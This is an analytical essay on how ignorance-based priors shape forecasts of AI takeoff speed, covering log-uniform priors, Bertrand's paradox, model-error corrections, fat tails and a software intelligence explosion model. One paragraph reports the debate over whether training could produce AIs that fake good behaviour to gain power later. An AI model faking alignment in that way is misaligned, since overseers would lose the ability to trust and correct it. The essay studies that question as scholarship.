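The man had applied indifference to "win" and "not win", although the first contains one combination of balls and the second contains millions. "You won't win" sounds like a bold claim to someone who thinks this way, but a person who says it is only declining to single out one combination. Antipredictions like this one sound startling because human experience makes a small part of the possibilities look large. Another example is "Aliens won't have a sense of humour", since humour may be rare among all possible minds even though every mind we know has it.

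Yudkowsky then turned to the idea that an AI might go from below human level to far above it in less than a week. A week is about 10⁴⁹ Planck times (the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is the natural unit of time in fundamental physics). He wrote that the timescale of humans, whose brains run at about 200 cycles a second, is not special on a logarithmic scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe. He argued that if an AI on 2-gigahertz processors goes through a foom at all, it will probably do so in fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them is not very wide on that scale. At two billion operations a second, those limits are about six days and 160 years. Yudkowsky concluded that it would take "less than a week or more than a century", and added that a slower AI would lose out to a faster one.

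He immediately called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". He offered it to show how a forecast can sound amazing while staying close to a maximum-entropy prior, which is roughly the least committal one. It would be unfair to treat it as his whole case for a fast takeoff, but it is an unusually clear example of getting a forecast from ignorance that readers can check.

Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, but his scale implies some. A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, so 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as 10 to 100. The age of the universe is about 10⁶¹ Planck times, so the prior spreads probability evenly over 61 powers of ten. About 49 of them lie below a week, fewer than four between a week and a century, and about eight above a century. These counts give the first row of the table, and the other rows change either the range or the scale.

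| Prior on the length of takeoff | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century | A year or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-uniform, Planck time to age of universe | 80% | 6% | 13% | 83% |
| Log-uniform, one processor cycle to age of universe | 56% | 14% | 30% | 62% |
| Log-uniform, one hour to 1,000 years | 32% | 54% | 14% | 57% |
| Uniform in plain time, zero to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 10% | 90% | 0.1% |
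| Uniform in plain time, zero to age of universe | about 1 in a trillion | 7 in a billion | nearly 100% | 7 in 100 billion |

The 80 percent in the first row is so high largely because the scale starts at the Planck time. In that row, 56 percent of the total probability goes to takeoffs shorter than one cycle of a 2-gigahertz processor, too short for the AI to carry out a single operation. Starting the scale at one cycle lowers the probability of a takeoff under a week to 56 percent. Running the scale from an hour to 1,000 years lowers that probability to 32 percent, and the range from a week to a century, which was supposed to be a narrow target, becomes the most likely of the three.

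Changing the scale matters even more. The third and fourth rows cover nearly the same durations, and both represent someone who claims to know only the range. But the probability of a takeoff lasting a year or less is 57 percent in one row and 0.1 percent in the other.

The lottery comparison hides this difficulty. We can calculate lottery odds by counting combinations of balls because we know the organisers use a machine designed to make every combination equally likely. Norton makes the same point about dice in *Problems for Probability*. The faces of a die have equal probabilities because we make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. The Australian was wrong about the odds because he ignored a well-understood mechanism. No comparable mechanism draws the length of a takeoff from a logarithmic scale.

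"Less than a week or more than a century" also leaves both possibilities open. To conclude that takeoff will take less than a week, Yudkowsky has to assume that fast AIs overtake slow ones. Suppose five AI projects each draw a takeoff length independently from the prior in the third row. The chance that at least one takes less than a week is 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85 percent. But the uncertainty is mostly about how intelligence and research work, which would be the same for all five projects. If all five must have the same takeoff length, the chance stays at 32 percent.

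One good point in the antiprediction is that people's familiarity with big changes taking years or decades is not, by itself, evidence that a takeoff would take that long. Better evidence comes from processes whose pace is known, such as building a chip factory or running a long experiment. These give us reason to think that human timescales matter for takeoff, and a prior that starts at the Planck time leaves this evidence out.

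A similar dispute has arisen over deceptive AI. In a 2023 report on whether AIs would fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith gave some weight to a "counting argument" that far more possible goals would lead an AI to behave this way than would not, so training may well produce one of them. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that such arguments rely on the principle of indifference, and that similar reasoning would lead us to predict, wrongly, that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new. The probability of deception depends on how likely training is to produce each kind of goal, which can't be settled by counting goals.

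### Can symmetry pick the right scale?

Jaynes thought critics had given up on the principle too early. He thought the details a problem leaves out help to solve it. Bertrand did not say how large the circle was or exactly where it lay, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on either. Jaynes therefore looked for a way of drawing random chords that would give the same distribution on a smaller circle inside the first and on a circle shifted slightly to one side. The condition on size rules out the answer 1/3, and the condition on position also rules out 1/4, which leaves 1/2.

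Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested his formula by standing over a five-inch circle drawn on the floor and tossing broom straws at it. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the formula. Jaynes explained that someone without enough skill to be sure of hitting the circle certainly can't produce one pattern on that circle and a different one on its neighbour.

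That explanation depends on knowing something about the person throwing. Alon Drory (2015) disputed the widely accepted view that Jaynes had found the unique symmetrical answer. According to R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015), Drory argued that the condition on position concerns how someone throws the straws, and that there are other ways to throw them. For instance, one could impale the straws on darts and throw the darts. No AI takeoff has happened yet, so we have no observations of takeoff comparable to the 128 throws.

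Still, Jaynes's method yields a specific prior for a quantity such as duration. If nothing in a problem depends on whether we measure time in seconds or minutes, the prior should have the same form in both units. The only prior that meets this condition has a probability density proportional to 1/t, where t is the duration. This is the Jeffreys prior for such a quantity, also called the log-uniform prior. This argument justifies Yudkowsky's logarithmic scale better than his remark about Planck times does.

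A log-uniform prior also solves the cube factory problem, in which van Fraassen considers cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres and asks how likely an edge is to be shorter than 2. A log-uniform prior on the edge gives log 2 / log 3, or 63 percent. A log-uniform prior on the area of a side gives log 4 / log 9, which is the same number because squaring a quantity doubles its logarithm and the 2s cancel. Similarly, for a takeoff lasting between a tenth of a year and ten years, log-uniform priors on duration and on speed both give a 50 percent probability that it takes a year or less.

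But that 50 percent depends on the range. The density 1/t adds up to infinity over all durations from zero to infinity, so a forecaster has to cut it off at both ends, and ignorance doesn't determine where. With a range of one hour to 1,000 years, the probability of a takeoff lasting a year or less is 57 percent. Raising the lower end to a month reduces this to 26 percent. Keeping the lower end at one hour and lowering the upper end to ten years raises it to 80 percent.

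Even before this, Norton doubts that the argument from units is secure. Jaynes imagined two equally ignorant people, one using minutes and the other seconds, and said that they must have the same prior because they know the same things. Norton objects that they also know how their units are related, so each can tell that one person's number will be sixty times the other's. Their situations are similar but not identical, so Jaynes has to rely on it being plausible that the difference doesn't matter. That isn't very plausible for takeoff. Someone with no sense of scale would give 1 to 10 seconds the same probability as 1 to 10 years, but anyone who knows that a large training run takes weeks or months has a reason not to.

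Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that log-uniform priors can still give conflicting answers. In Milne's example, a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, at least 1 of them water and at least 1 wine. The probability that at least half is water is 27 percent under a log-uniform prior on water's share of the glass, but 50 percent under a log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water. Log-uniform priors stay consistent when a quantity is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but converting water's share into this ratio also takes subtraction, because the water and wine add up to a fixed total.

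Suppose AI will be far beyond human ability exactly ten years from now, so that the wait for human-level AI and the takeoff after it add up to ten years, and suppose each lasts at least a tenth of a year. A log-uniform prior on the length of the takeoff gives a 50 percent chance that the takeoff lasts a year or less. A log-uniform prior on the length of the wait gives a 2 percent chance, because the wait would have to last at least nine years. One on the ratio between the two lengths gives 26 percent. Because the first two priors give different probabilities for the same event, someone equally ignorant about the wait and the takeoff can't have a log-uniform prior on both.

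Jaynes said he didn't know how to solve the wine and water problem. He suggested that it specifies so little that no answer can satisfy all the resulting conditions. Norton proves a general version of this. If we know only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, many ways of relabeling its values leave the problem unchanged, but no probability distribution is unchanged by all of them. This is a particular difficulty for the argument from ignorance, because the less a forecaster knows, the more of these conditions a prior has to meet.

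### The least committal prior

Jaynes also proposed choosing the prior with maximum entropy, where entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us. Of all the distributions that fit what we know, this prior leaves us the most uncertain. He argued that anything more definite would be a bias with no evidence behind it.

With a finite list of cases and no other information, maximising entropy means giving each case the same probability, so the result still depends on the list. When a quantity is continuous and we know only its range, the standard measure of entropy is greatest for a flat distribution. The result then depends on whether we maximise the entropy of duration, which gives the 9 percent from earlier, or of speed, which gives the 91 percent.

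The problem is worse without an upper limit, because the rule then gives no final forecast. If takeoff lasts between zero and N years and every year is equally likely, the probability that it takes a year or less is 1/N, which is 1 percent when N is 100 and 0.01 percent when N is 10,000. Entropy keeps growing as N grows, so the rule always favors a larger N and a slower takeoff. If the rule is applied to speed instead, again with no upper limit, the forecast moves towards certainty of a fast takeoff.

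Shackel and Rowbottom show that maximum entropy also fails on Bertrand's chord. Infinitely many ways of choosing a chord have unlimited entropy, so none of them is the single most uncertain. If they give different probabilities for a long chord, the paradox returns. If they all give the same probability, it must be 1/2, because for any method that makes long chords more likely, there is a corresponding one that makes the others more likely. But the same reasoning gives a probability of 1/2 each to chords shorter than half the triangle's side and to chords between half the side and the whole of it. These two groups include all the chords that aren't long, so their combined probability would be 1, when it should be 1/2.

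The rule is more useful when a forecaster has real information to put into it. If there were good evidence that the average takeoff length was five years, maximum entropy applied to duration would give an exponential distribution, and the probability of a year or less would be 1 − e^(−1/5), or 18 percent. The forecaster would still need to justify both the five-year average and the choice to apply the rule to duration. Modellers who put flat or log-uniform priors on the parameters of a takeoff model have to make the same choices.

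### Why the paradox survives

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Nicholas Shackel argues that there are only two ways to defend the principle against the paradox. One can argue that Bertrand's question mixes up several questions, each with its own answer, or that it is a single question with a single answer.

The problem with separating the questions is that people use the principle precisely when they don't know which method of choosing chords applies. Van Fraassen had made a similar point, that we no longer need the principle if someone tells us which quantity to treat as evenly spread. A forecaster who wants a probability for takeoff isn't helped by hearing that 9 percent is right if durations are evenly spread and 91 percent if speeds are.

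Jaynes's solution belongs to the other kind, and Shackel thinks it answers a narrower question than Bertrand's. A straw that crosses one circle may also cross the next, so tossing straws links the chords of different circles. Bertrand asked about a chord of any circle, and his question doesn't require that link. Shackel therefore rejects Jaynes's claim that imagining straws doesn't distort the problem.

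A forecaster might try to avoid choosing a scale by treating the possible scales as equally good. For takeoff, she might give a third of the weight each to duration, speed and the logarithm of duration, which yield 9, 91 and 50 percent and average 50 percent. But another forecaster might add the calendar date on which the takeoff ends. Treating all dates as equally likely gives 9 percent again, which lowers the average to 40 percent. The date may be only duration under another name, but excluding it for that reason requires a rule for deciding which scales count as different and how much weight to give scales that are nearly the same. Shackel calls applying indifference to methods "meta-indifference". He argues that it recreates the original paradox at the level of methods, since there are also many ways to spread probability evenly over them, and that repeating the move leads to an endless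 regress.

Shackel claims that nobody has found a solution and that there is no reason to expect one, but he doesn't claim to have proved that none exists. The debate is still going on. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, a paper from November 2026, is a reply to his 2024 book on the subject.

### Is total ignorance a probability at all?

Norton draws a more radical conclusion from these puzzles. He thinks the principle of indifference is fine, and the mistake is to assume that complete ignorance must be expressed as probabilities.

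He imagines waiting for a coded message about two things, "land" and "sea". There are two code books, and any code that means some statement in one book means its negation in the other. You decide how strongly to believe each possible message, and then discover that you had the wrong book. If you know nothing about the message, this discovery should not change your beliefs, so you must have believed "sea" and "not sea" equally. You can express this with probabilities by giving each a half. But the same reasoning applies to "land and sea" and its negation, and to every other statement that could be true or false. If "land" and "land and sea" each had a probability of a half, "land and not sea" would have a probability of zero, although it too should have a half.

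Norton gives all such statements the same degree of belief, which he calls I for ignorance. He accepts that these values can't be added like ordinary numbers, since a whole range of possibilities gets the same I as any part of it. White considers this absurd, and the two disagree about little else here. White thinks evidence must support a range better than it supports one part of it, so we can't have been equally ignorant about all the parts and all the ranges. Norton thinks that when we are completely ignorant, we have no more support for the range than for the part.

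For takeoff, the claims "under a week", "under a year", "over a year" and "over a century" would all get the value I. Someone in that state of ignorance can't call a fast takeoff likely or unlikely, or give it a "substantial" probability. Norton admits that this state resists Bayesian updating, so it is a poor starting point for a forecast meant to improve as evidence comes in. Another reply represents ignorance with a set of probability functions instead of one, but Norton isn't satisfied with that either.

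Probably nobody is completely ignorant about takeoff. People know roughly how fast computers run, how long training takes and how quickly past systems have improved. Norton accepts equal probabilities when our ignorance is only partial and we know enough to pick the right way to divide up the possibilities, and a forecaster may be able to meet that condition. Suppose she argues that AI research can't complete a takeoff in less than a month, that thirty years is a generous upper limit, and that she should use a logarithmic scale because obstacles tend to multiply delays. If she spreads her probability evenly on that scale, a takeoff of a year or less has a probability of 42 percent. If she then learns that the necessary experiments take at least six months, the probability drops to 17 percent. Critics can dispute both limits and the choice of scale, because each rests on a claim about AI research.

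## Does not knowing the mechanism widen a forecast, and in which direction?

Many forecasters know enough about AI research to name a takeoff speed that seems about right to them, but not enough to say which mechanism would produce it. They are often right to widen the forecast, putting more probability on both very fast and very slow takeoffs, but this doesn't always raise the probability of a fast takeoff.

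Suppose AI would take ten years to go from human level to far beyond it if progress kept its earlier pace. Takeoff then lasts a year or less if progress speeds up at least tenfold on average. Let T be the base-10 logarithm of that speed-up, so T is 0 if the pace stays the same, 1 if it rises tenfold and 2 if it rises a hundredfold.

### Spread within and between mechanisms

Statisticians measure spread by the variance, or by its square root, the standard deviation. If M is the mechanism that turns out to be right, the law of total variance says that

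Var(T) = E[Var(T|M)] + Var(E[T|M]).

The first term is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the mechanism. The second term is the variance between the mechanisms' average forecasts, which exists only because we don't know which mechanism is right.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent credence to each of two hypotheses about the mechanism. Under the bottleneck hypothesis, slow experiments limit progress, and the best guess is that it keeps its old pace (T = 0, where T is the base-10 logarithm of the speed-up). Under the feedback hypothesis, AI speeds up its own research, and the best guess is a tenfold speed-up (T = 1). Each hypothesis leaves a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of two in either direction, so the variance would be 0.09 if the forecaster knew the mechanism. The average T across the two hypotheses is 0.5, a speed-up of about three times. Both best guesses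 lie 0.5 away from that average, which adds 0.25 to the variance. Not knowing the mechanism therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total variance of 0.34. Evidence that strongly favoured one hypothesis would remove most of that part.

The variance doesn't measure how likely a fast takeoff is, though. A tenfold speed-up has a 50 percent chance under the feedback hypothesis and almost none under the bottleneck hypothesis. Someone with a credence of 20 percent in feedback therefore gives a fast takeoff a 10 percent chance, while someone with a credence of 80 percent gives it 40 percent, even though they are equally unsure about the mechanism and their forecasts have the same variance, 0.25.

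It also isn't always clear whether disagreement between studies reflects different mechanisms. The economist Martin Weitzman faced this problem when he combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The typical study gave a 5 percent chance of more than 6.4°C. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, preferred to treat the studies more like repeated draws from one correct model, which would make extreme warming less probable. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that most climate scientists see the studies as different models using different methods. He conceded that Nordhaus's approach might cut the 5 percent to 2 percent, which he still found disturbing.

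The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about AI in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. He says that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to have a broad forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and suggests that mixing the forecasts of three experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. His reasoning about arrival dates also applies to takeoff speeds if the experts have different information. If they all rely on the same few growth models, mixing their forecasts doesn't account for errors those models share.

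### Widening around a fixed centre

Suppose a forecaster keeps the same best guess but becomes less sure of it. The table assumes that T is normally distributed. A standard deviation of 0.3 means a factor of two in either direction, 0.6 a factor of four and 1.2 a factor of sixteen.

| Standard deviation of T | Chance of a tenfold speed-up, best guess 3 times | Chance of a tenfold speed-up, best guess 20 times |
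| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 69% |
| 1.2 | 33% | 60% |

Both columns move towards 50 percent because widening the curve puts more of it on the opposite side of the threshold from the best guess. Ignorance therefore raises a low forecast of fast takeoff and lowers a high one. Someone who gives a fast takeoff 84 percent can't justify that number by saying "nobody knows how intelligence works", because taking the ignorance more seriously would lower it.

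In this example, widening the forecast can't by itself raise the probability above 50 percent. A forecaster who starts with a best guess of three times and ends up at 70 percent must also have changed the best guess, and that requires an argument about AI research.

Widening a forecast moves the probability towards 50 percent only if the curve also widens equally on both sides, and learning about a new mechanism rarely widens it equally. Suppose the forecaster with a best guess of three times and a standard deviation of 0.3 hears a good argument that progress might slow down once AI companies run out of money and data. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of this, and her best guess in that case is 0.3 times the old pace. Her variance more than triples, from 0.09 to 0.30, but her probability of a fast takeoff falls from 4 percent to just under 3 percent. If she had widened the curve symmetrically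 to the same variance, that probability would have risen to 17 percent.

So the direction depends on what the new possibilities are. A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power artificial general intelligence would need by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary dialogue about the report, in which a character named Humbali tells Yudkowsky that expecting AI sooner means packing more probability into fewer years. Humbali says that since Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his forecast out, which would also make it later.

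Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is much more spread out than Cotra's, but it implies about a 99 percent chance that AI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years, which Humbali admits would be overconfident. The flat prior on durations up to 1,000 years, which gives a takeoff of a year or less only a 0.1 percent chance, is overconfident in the same way. A forecaster who becomes less sure of an argument should move back towards what she would have believed without it, which may be a narrow forecast or a wide one.

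Yudkowsky also disputed the assumption that unknown errors are equally likely in both directions. An older estimate assumed that creating AI would take as much computation as the whole of evolution, about 10⁴³ operations. He thought one could tell this was too high before knowing what better method researchers would find, because researchers' knowledge tends to accumulate. Someone who accepts this should lower the estimate as well as widen its range.

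Later data support him on the direction of the error in Cotra's forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from 2026, her report and a successor by Tom Davidson projected that the effective computing power for training AI would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than expected. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Putting the newer figures into Davidson's model moves its date for AGI to 2030.

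Cotra's report had given a probability of less than 10 percent to timelines as short as the current median forecast. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had criticised it for using single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Ranges would have given more probability to both early and late dates, but they wouldn't have moved the centre of the forecast as the new data did. According to the essay, some critics committed the safe uncertainty fallacy by taking the report's flaws as a reason to relax.

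### When the model may be wrong

A forecaster can also doubt the whole model behind a forecast. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple correction for this. They point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

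Their example is a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total chance of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

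Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Experts make such mistakes even when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.

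For takeoff, suppose a forecaster trusts a model 80 percent and gives a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance if the model is wrong. If the model gives a fast takeoff 2 percent, the corrected forecast is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%.

If the model's estimate is 90 percent, the same correction lowers it to 76 percent. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones. They discuss only increases because they are interested in arguments that a disaster is very unlikely.

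The correction pulls every forecast towards 20 percent, not 50, because the forecaster chose 20 percent as the probability to use if the model is wrong. This is a probability under the catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the mechanism hypotheses under consideration is right. The model can't supply this probability, since it applies only when the model fails. Ord and colleagues call the corresponding term the most difficult part of their formula to estimate, and say few people would dispute that we have very little idea what value to give it.

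The choice matters a lot for low forecasts:

| Chance of fast takeoff if the model is wrong | Corrected forecast, model gives 2% | Corrected forecast, model gives 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.8% | 72% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 76% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 82% |

The guess contributes 4 of the 5.6 percentage points in the middle row. Raising the guess to 50 percent doubles the forecast, and lowering it to 1 percent takes the forecast below the model's own 2 percent. The possibility that the model is wrong therefore supports a higher probability of fast takeoff only if the forecaster can also defend the figure in the left-hand column.

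Under Scott Alexander's rule for total uncertainty, the forecaster would put 50 percent there, but that brings back the problem of how to divide the possibilities. A better choice is the probability she would have given before seeing the model, if she had reasons for it. Past technologies might supply a base rate.

She can also ask how the model is most likely to fail. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, and leaving out a source of heat would make his estimate too low. Similarly, a takeoff model that fails because it leaves out AI's contribution to AI research is probably too slow, while one that fails because it leaves out the time experiments take is probably too fast. So 20 percent may be too low for the first model and too high for the second.

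A second model can reduce the weight on the guess. If a forecaster gives each of two models an 80 percent chance of being right and their failures are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4 percent. But two models that use the same growth equation are likely to fail together.

A forecaster can also easily make the correction twice. Applying it again to the 5.6 percent gives 8.5 percent, and repeating it enough times brings any forecast close to 20 percent, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. If a forecast already allows for model error, a reminder that it might be wrong isn't a reason to change it.

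### When the spread is unknown too

The standard deviations of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 were assumptions. In practice a forecaster has to estimate the spread from limited evidence, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than a normal curve implies.

Suppose a forecaster thinks speed-ups follow a normal curve on the logarithmic scale and is sure of its centre, but has only five relevant past cases from which to estimate the spread. Many standard deviations fit five cases reasonably well, so she should average the corresponding curves, giving more weight to those that fit better. If she starts with a log-uniform prior on the standard deviation, the average is a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has fatter tails, because the wide curves give far more probability to extreme outcomes than the narrow ones do.

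The difference is enormous far from the centre. A normal curve gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of a result more than four standard deviations above the centre, while her t distribution gives about 1 in 190, using the standard deviation estimated from the five cases.

The effect on a forecast of fast takeoff is much smaller, because the one-year threshold isn't as far into the tail. With a best guess of a threefold speed-up and an estimated standard deviation of 0.3, fat tails raise the chance of a tenfold speed-up from 4 to 7 percent. With a best guess of twentyfold, they lower it from 84 to 82 percent. They matter more for forecasts of extremely fast takeoff. With the threefold best guess, they raise the chance of a thousandfold speed-up from practically zero to about 1 in 5,000. More cases would make the tails thinner.

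### Median and mean

People talk about risk in terms of the average outcome they expect as well as probabilities, and widening a forecast has a much larger effect on the average.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution. A lognormal distribution is lopsided: a speed-up can't fall below zero, but it can be a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Widening the curve leaves the median unchanged, since half the probability is still on each side, but it raises the mean because very large values add so much to the average. If the standard deviation is σ on the base-10 log scale, the mean is the median multiplied by 10 to the power 1.15σ².

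Here is what this does to the forecaster with a best guess of three times:

| Standard deviation of T | Chance of a tenfold speed-up | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up | Mean length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4% | 3 times | 3.8 times | 4.2 years |
| 0.6 | 19% | 3 times | 7.8 times | 8.7 years |
| 1.2 | 33% | 3 times | 136 times | 152 years |

The forecast in the last row gives only a one in three chance of a takeoff of a year or less. Its mean speed-up is 136 times, which could be mistaken for a confident forecast of a takeoff lasting a few weeks, but the chance of a speed-up at least that large is about 8 percent. Speed-ups of more than a thousand times account for three quarters of the mean, though their probability is less than 2 percent.

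The last column shows that the mean length of takeoff also rises, to 152 years, while the median is three years and four months in every row. If the speed-up is lognormal, so is the length of takeoff, so widening the forecast adds some extremely slow takeoffs as well as extremely fast ones. Someone could use the same forecast to alarm people by quoting the mean speed-up or to reassure them by quoting the mean length.

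Actual forecasts are often lopsided in this way. Forethought's essay describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the *AI 2027* scenario, considers 2028 the single most likely year, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

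The mean speed-up still matters. If the harm from a takeoff grows in proportion to its speed, the mean is the right number for deciding how much to spend on preparing for it, though it doesn't measure how likely a fast takeoff is.

If the spread is unknown too, the mean can become infinite. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used this to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could fail for climate change. He guessed, very roughly, that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, warming had a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10°C within about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 20°C. His main argument didn't rely on those figures.

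Weitzman considered how much people should give up now to have a little more to live on in a future that climate change might ruin. The poorer that future is, the more a little extra is worth. If the logarithm of future outcomes followed a normal curve whose spread people knew, very bad outcomes would become unlikely faster than the extra became valuable, so its average value would be finite. If people have to learn the spread from a limited number of observations, they get a Student t distribution instead. Its tail shrinks too slowly to offset the rising value, so the average is infinite however many observations they have. Weitzman called his general version of this result the Dismal Theorem.

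The main objection, made by Nordhaus (2010) in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, is that this result requires both fat tails and losses that grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition was unrealistic, because a society that reasoned this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit. If the loss from ruin is extremely large but finite, the expected loss is finite too. Nordhaus also found that the tail of historical collapses in consumption didn't seem fat enough for the theorem to apply.

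Weitzman had already put a limit on the losses, and argued that this didn't solve the problem because the answer, though finite, depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set. In his reply to an earlier version of the critique, he added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from an assumption about values as much as from ignorance, but Weitzman's point about the limit still holds.

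The same thing happens with takeoff speeds, even without fat tails. The forecast with a mean speed-up of 136 times would have a lower mean if physical limits capped the speed-up and anything higher counted as the maximum. The mean would be 94 with a maximum of 10,000 times, 52 with a maximum of 1,000, and 19 with a maximum of 100. The chance of a takeoff lasting a year or less is 33 percent in all three cases.

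## How do takeoff models turn ignorance into numbers?

A forecaster can use a model of AI research to calculate how much AI progress will speed up, instead of assuming a figure. Nobody knows most of the model's inputs well, such as how quickly good ideas get harder to find. So the modeller gives each input a range and a prior, and has to choose a scale for each one, as Yudkowsky did for the length of takeoff.

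The most detailed example is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ask what happens once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They suppose that a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They also assume that the company adds no computing hardware from then on and that nobody slows the work for safety checks. If AI's improvements to AI software then made progress accelerate, that would be a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data and everything else except computing power.

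Davidson and Houlden ask how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into a single year. About three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden don't forecast how long a takeoff would last, so turning their results into a probability of fast takeoff requires deciding how many years of progress at that pace lie between human-level AI and AI far beyond that level.

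### The feedback loop

Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the contest with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling is shorter. If nothing stopped this, the software in this example would become infinitely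 good after eight months.

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the fizzle r is about 0.6, and in the explosion it is about 1.7. The dividing line is 1, where each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last and there are twice as many researchers to do it.

Davidson and Houlden turn this into a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

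next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here p measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Twice as many researchers multiply the pace of research by 2^p, which is 1.23 when p is 0.3. With that p, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, about 14 percent less if r is 3.6, and about 37 percent more if r is 0.4.

Software can't improve forever, so they also assume a limit. Each time software doubles, they reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. Even if r starts above 1, it eventually falls below 1 and progress slows.

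That leaves four inputs to choose:

| Input | Range | Median | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 | Uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |

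They draw a random value for each input, run the rule forward, and repeat this many times. In 57 percent of the runs, at least three years' worth of progress happens within one year. In 18 percent, at least ten years' worth does. They recommend rounding these to about 60 and 20 percent, and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

In the scenario described, the chance of a fast takeoff is about 60 percent if AI needs three years' worth of progress to get far beyond human level, and about 20 percent if it needs ten. Extra hardware would raise both figures, and pauses for safety would lower them.

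### From a measured 1.4 to a median of 1.2

The estimate of r starts from data. The research group Epoch AI compared the growth in the number of researchers working on image recognition with the growth in the efficiency of training image recognition systems. As Forethought's earlier report explains, its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments:

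| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve AI after its main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware with easy improvements to find | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can automate research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

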